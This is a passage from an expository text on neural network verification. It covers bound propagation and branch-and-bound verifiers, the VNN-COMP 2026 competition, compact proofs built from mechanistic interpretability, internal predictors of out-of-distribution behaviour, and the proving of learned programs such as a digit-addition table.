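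We can fix this by splitting the range at zero. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second unit always outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. For $x$ from −1 to 0, the first unit always outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so these two calculations certify the bound for infinitely many inputs.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, $\text{relu}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$, so

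$$f(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1$$

The $x$ cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, keep track of how each unit depends on the input.

### What automatic verifiers can handle

Neural network verifiers automate these steps. For example, α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds through all the layers and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, a verifier splits the problem and bounds each part again, which is called *branch and bound*. It can split the range of an input, or split a ReLU into its positive and negative cases. Many tools search for a counterexample first, because one is enough to disprove the property.

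In the worst case, each ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units give about $10^{15}$ cases. Good bounds rule out most cases early, but they tend to loosen with depth because each layer adds another approximation. Splitting the input ranges works well only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving the ranges of all 3,072 inputs of a small colour picture gives more than $10^{900}$.

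*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition, held in July, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. That classifier takes 150,000 input values, and its 18 problems had an average of 20 minutes of computing time each. Other networks help aircraft avoid collisions, control machines, run power grids or detect malware. A network's inclusion in the benchmarks means that the tools could attempt it, but not that any tool proved every condition on its output.

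For image classifiers, the property is often *local robustness*, which means that no pixel change smaller than a stated size alters the predicted class of a given image. A proof covers every such change, including any an attacker might choose. But each proof applies to only one image and the altered versions of it, so proofs for 200 images don't show that the classifier is robust on another. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, which makes it more practical to prove properties over large parts of their domain.

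For the adding network, a developer could fix the digits in the last ten columns of two 20-digit numbers, leave the other 20 digits open, and try to prove that the last ten digits of the answer are right. One successful proof would cover $10^{20}$ pairs. But there are $10^{20}$ ways to fill the last ten columns, so a proof for the whole domain would have to leave most of those digits open too, and its bounds would have to capture how the network carries.

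The reliability of a "proved" verdict also depends on the tool. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, one entrant, SobolBox, may report that a property holds because it found no violation among sampled and optimised inputs. Its developer calls this method high-confidence but unsound, so the verdict isn't a certificate. The runner-up, vibecheck, is a verifier built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its high ranking is good evidence that it works, but a user who needs certainty would want a separate, simpler program to check its proofs.

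Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a property that they prove by a small margin may fail on a computer. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to check counterexamples. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could still get different verdicts on other setups.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

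Verifiers mostly work from a network's architecture and weights without knowing what the network has learned. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated how much such knowledge can shorten a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, with different random seeds, to find the largest of $K$ whole numbers from 0 to 63. In the main experiment $K$ was 4, the largest value for which they could still run every possible input (about 17 million). The networks were right on 99.92% of these inputs on average.

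They wanted to prove a lower bound $b$ on this accuracy with less work:

$$b\le\Pr_{x}\big[f(x)\text{ is right}\big]$$

where $x$ is uniformly random. This is an in-distribution claim, but a proof replaces the usual sample. It doesn't say which inputs the network gets wrong.

The networks all work in much the same way. They attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 40, the 50 gets practically all the attention, but if the other three are 49, it gets only about 53%. As with Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks, numbers that are close together leave the smallest margin for error.

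The first shortcut in the proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input 12, 7, 40, 33, the proof keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 33, and fills the other places with copies of a single number from the list, as in 12, 12, 40, 33 and 7, 7, 40, 33. If the network is right on all such simplified lists, with an allowance for their order, it must be right on the original. The proof therefore considers combinations of three numbers instead of four. Together with the reuse of intermediate results, this cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

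Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so a proof can group them and treat each one as the worst in the group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
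| The same, without the correction described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention and direct path as well | 2 million | 28.3% |

Guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the last bound shows that the networks learned something. But the networks are almost perfectly accurate, and the shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy.

Some of the loss comes from the same mistake as in the interval calculation. A short proof may bound the sum of two quantities that both depend on $y$ by taking the worst case of each separately, even if the two worst cases need different values of $y$. For example, if $y$ and $z$ are between 0 and 1, the minimums of $-y$ and $y+0.1z$ are −1 and 0, which add up to −1, although the sum of the two quantities is never below 0. Gross and colleagues first average the second quantity over $z$ and add the average to the first, which cancels the $y$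 terms. Then they bound the small remainder separately. This correction gives exactly 0 in the example, and in their proofs it raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

They couldn't overcome the build-up of small errors. The calculation that sets the attention is almost entirely a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next largest, so replacing the whole calculation with this pattern changes little. But the calculation is a product of several matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy it proves is useless. This problem could be much worse in a deep network. If each of 20 layers could at worst double an error, a proof would have to allow for a millionfold increase, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

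Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with assumptions about typical behaviour. Wu and Hilton's recombined activations take this approach but give an estimate rather than a proof.

A great advantage of compact proofs over most uses of interpretability is that a wrong explanation loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate the proof. For proofs that simplify the attention to one pattern, the bound was tighter in networks where that pattern was more dominant. The bound can therefore serve as a score for the explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four kinds of interpretability method against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising for reasons like this. (Jaburi had contributed to one of the 2024 proofs.) Their assessment supports using compact proofs as a standard for explanations, but the problem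 of growing errors remains. The 2024 networks had only one layer and lacked the feed-forward layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

A developer who can't prove how a network will behave may still find signs of it in the network's internals. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classify bracket strings. Every training string either was correctly nested, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or had unequal numbers. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The 1,000 OOD test strings, such as ")(", had equal numbers in the wrong order, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

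The networks had one to three layers and differed in random seed, number of attention heads (units that select which positions to read from) and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). All scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Most of the rest fell in between.

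Li and colleagues then looked for heads that, on ordinary strings, distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. A correctly nested string has no such positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the OOD strings. Of the networks that rejected most of the OOD strings, 32% had no such head.

The 96% depends partly on how common the nesting rule was among these networks. A better measure is how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that uses the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

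| Predictor | Familiar training settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 85% | 73% |
| Five general attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 95% | 54% |

Looking inside the networks was less useful than knowing how they had been trained when the settings were familiar. The one-layer networks also made this test easier, because none of them learned nesting and none had such heads. The last column is more relevant to a developer with a new kind of network. In that column, the settings were almost useless, but the internal signs still helped.

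Internal signs that predict a behaviour don't have to cause it. Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of nesting-related head but strengthened it in networks with the other type, so the second type had been interfering with the behaviour it predicted. The intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, so a developer who tested the heads' importance on ordinary data would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

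A more worrying exception is that eighteen one-layer networks judged the OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it fails on half of the invalid ones, so their outputs on those strings didn't reveal it. Weight decay seems to remove the rule, which suggests that it was left over from early in training.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". Ranking the models by whether they had an attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary was correct 76% of the time, but disabling those heads changed almost nothing.

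Signs of this kind also exist in larger networks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) measures how a classifier arranges its activations for each class of familiar images. It compares an older and a newer set of published weights for each of 20 image architectures. The newer weights were always more accurate on familiar data, but where the older weights gave each class a richer arrangement, by two of these measures, they transferred better to new classes. This helps with choosing between models, but it doesn't predict how often an unchanged classifier will fail, because the test retrains the last layer for the new classes.

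### Interpretations can fail out of distribution too

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that examining a network's mechanism should count as a way of evaluating it, because the mechanism may reveal a shortcut before the shortcut causes a failure. They require an interpretation to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards.

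They rate attention patterns as failing all three, including prediction. The bracket experiment is evidence against that rating, at least for small networks and two rules known in advance. It also meets their standard for a good test, because the interpretation was based on ordinary inputs and the prediction was about different ones.

In their example, every doctor in some training texts is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation masculine might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and texts like these can't be used to tell which. Responding to "doctor" would mean the model is biased, while responding to "male" would not. An interpretation based on familiar inputs can therefore fail on unfamiliar ones, just as the rule it describes can.

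This has happened with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found using chat-format text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text from the same model. Other work found that the features depend on the autoencoder's training data. Similarly, Activation Oracles produce made-up details when the activations don't determine the answer.

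A developer should therefore treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about how the model will behave on particular untested inputs. If the adding network's activations seem to show that it tracks carries across only eight columns, the developer should write down the prediction that it will fail on sums that carry across nine, and then test it on some. If the prediction is correct, the developer has reason to trust the interpretation more where nobody can check the answers, but only for similar inputs.

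### Learning a program and proving it

Proving things about a short program is much easier than proving them about a network, and training can produce such a program directly. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes ∂ILP, which uses gradient descent to search for logical rules, then extracts a program and discards the network. Its developers, Evans and Grefenstette, report that after training on whole numbers from 0 to 6, the learned program worked on numbers of any size. That conclusion comes from the form of the program, which has no component that becomes less accurate as numbers grow. A certificate also needs a proof that the rules are correct.

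Such a proof can be short. Suppose training produced a program that adds from right to left. In each column, it looks up the two digits $a$ and $b$ and the incoming carry $c$ in a table, which supplies the digit to write, $s$, and the next carry, $c'$. The table has only 200 entries, so a developer can check that every one satisfies

$$a+b+c=s+10c'$$

Let $A_n$ and $B_n$ be the numbers formed by the last $n$ digits of the inputs, $S_n$ the number formed by the $n$ digits written so far, and $c_n$ the current carry. The aim is to prove that after every column

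$$A_n+B_n=S_n+c_n\,10^n$$

This is true at the start, when everything is 0. If it is true after $n$ columns, the next column adds $(a+b)\,10^n$ to the left-hand side. The checked equation gives $a+b+c_n=s+10c_{n+1}$, so the new right-hand side is $S_n+s\,10^n+c_{n+1}10^{n+1}$. The first two terms are $S_{n+1}$, so the equation also holds after $n+1$ columns. Once the digits run out, the program writes any remaining carry in front. Together with the two hundred checks, this argument proves that the program correctly adds whole numbers of any length.

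The argument doesn't require the table to come from a program. Wei's multiplication network applies one local rule everywhere and rounds after each step, so a developer might be able to check all its local cases and write a similar proof. Most networks don't have such a small set of cases to check.

### Does exact execution explain extrapolation?

Rocha and colleagues argue more broadly that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the operation it carries out has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A fitted approximation may be accurate in the training range, but nothing guarantees that it is accurate elsewhere. Training may still use approximations. For example, a neural network can suggest programs as long as it doesn't compute the final answer.

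Their simplest example is a ReLU network trained on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. Beyond 3 it continues in roughly a straight line, $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36 and 591 at $x=100$ instead of 10,000. The same kind of network can learn $|x|$, the function computed by the two-unit network at the start of this section, and be correct at any $x$, because $|x|$ is made of two straight lines. The difference between $x^2$ and $|x|$ is good evidence that failure here depends on which functions the network can represent, not just on the amount of data.

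In another experiment, they trained several methods on $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ using points near the origin. Farther out, a group of neural networks had errors above 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. A search over formulas recovered the function when sine was among the available operations, but returned a wrong formula when they removed it.

In that case, a poor fit to the training data revealed the mistake, but a wrong program can also fit the data. The rule that adds only the last 15 digits, for example, is an exact program that fits every training pair. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong structure is wrong everywhere in the same way. Exact execution makes such a mistake easier to find by reading the program but doesn't prevent it, as Kutakh's letter-writing problem showed.

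Rocha and colleagues don't present their criterion as a theorem. If "generalises" means being right on every input, the criterion is close to a restatement of that definition, because a method is right everywhere exactly when it computes the right function. The criterion is too strict if "generalises" also covers being right most of the time on a new distribution. Many of the image classifiers that Miller and colleagues fitted kept much of their accuracy on new data. A classifier also doesn't need exact internal values, because picking the class with the highest score removes small errors.

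A narrower and more useful question is which fitted components lie on the path from the input to a given output, since their limits may affect that output. For example, when a language model adds by running Python, only the copying of the numbers is fitted. A developer can answer this question from a description of the system alone, and so learn where to look before running any tests.

For many tasks, the right process may have no short description. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Models trained to write a program did better on precise calculations and combinations of several ideas, while models of the same architecture trained to predict the answer directly did better on vaguer visual concepts. The two approaches solved different puzzles, and combining them worked best.

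A proof also needs a formal statement of correct behaviour. Addition has one, but nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Developers can still prove partial requirements, such as that a slight change in brightness never changes the diagnosis on a given scan. The specification language introduced for the 2026 verification competition can also describe several runs of the same network, so a verifier could in principle prove a metamorphic relation for every input in a region, where testers could previously only check a sample. A network that always reports a healthy lung would meet the brightness requirement on every scan, so developers still need X-rays that doctors have labelled.
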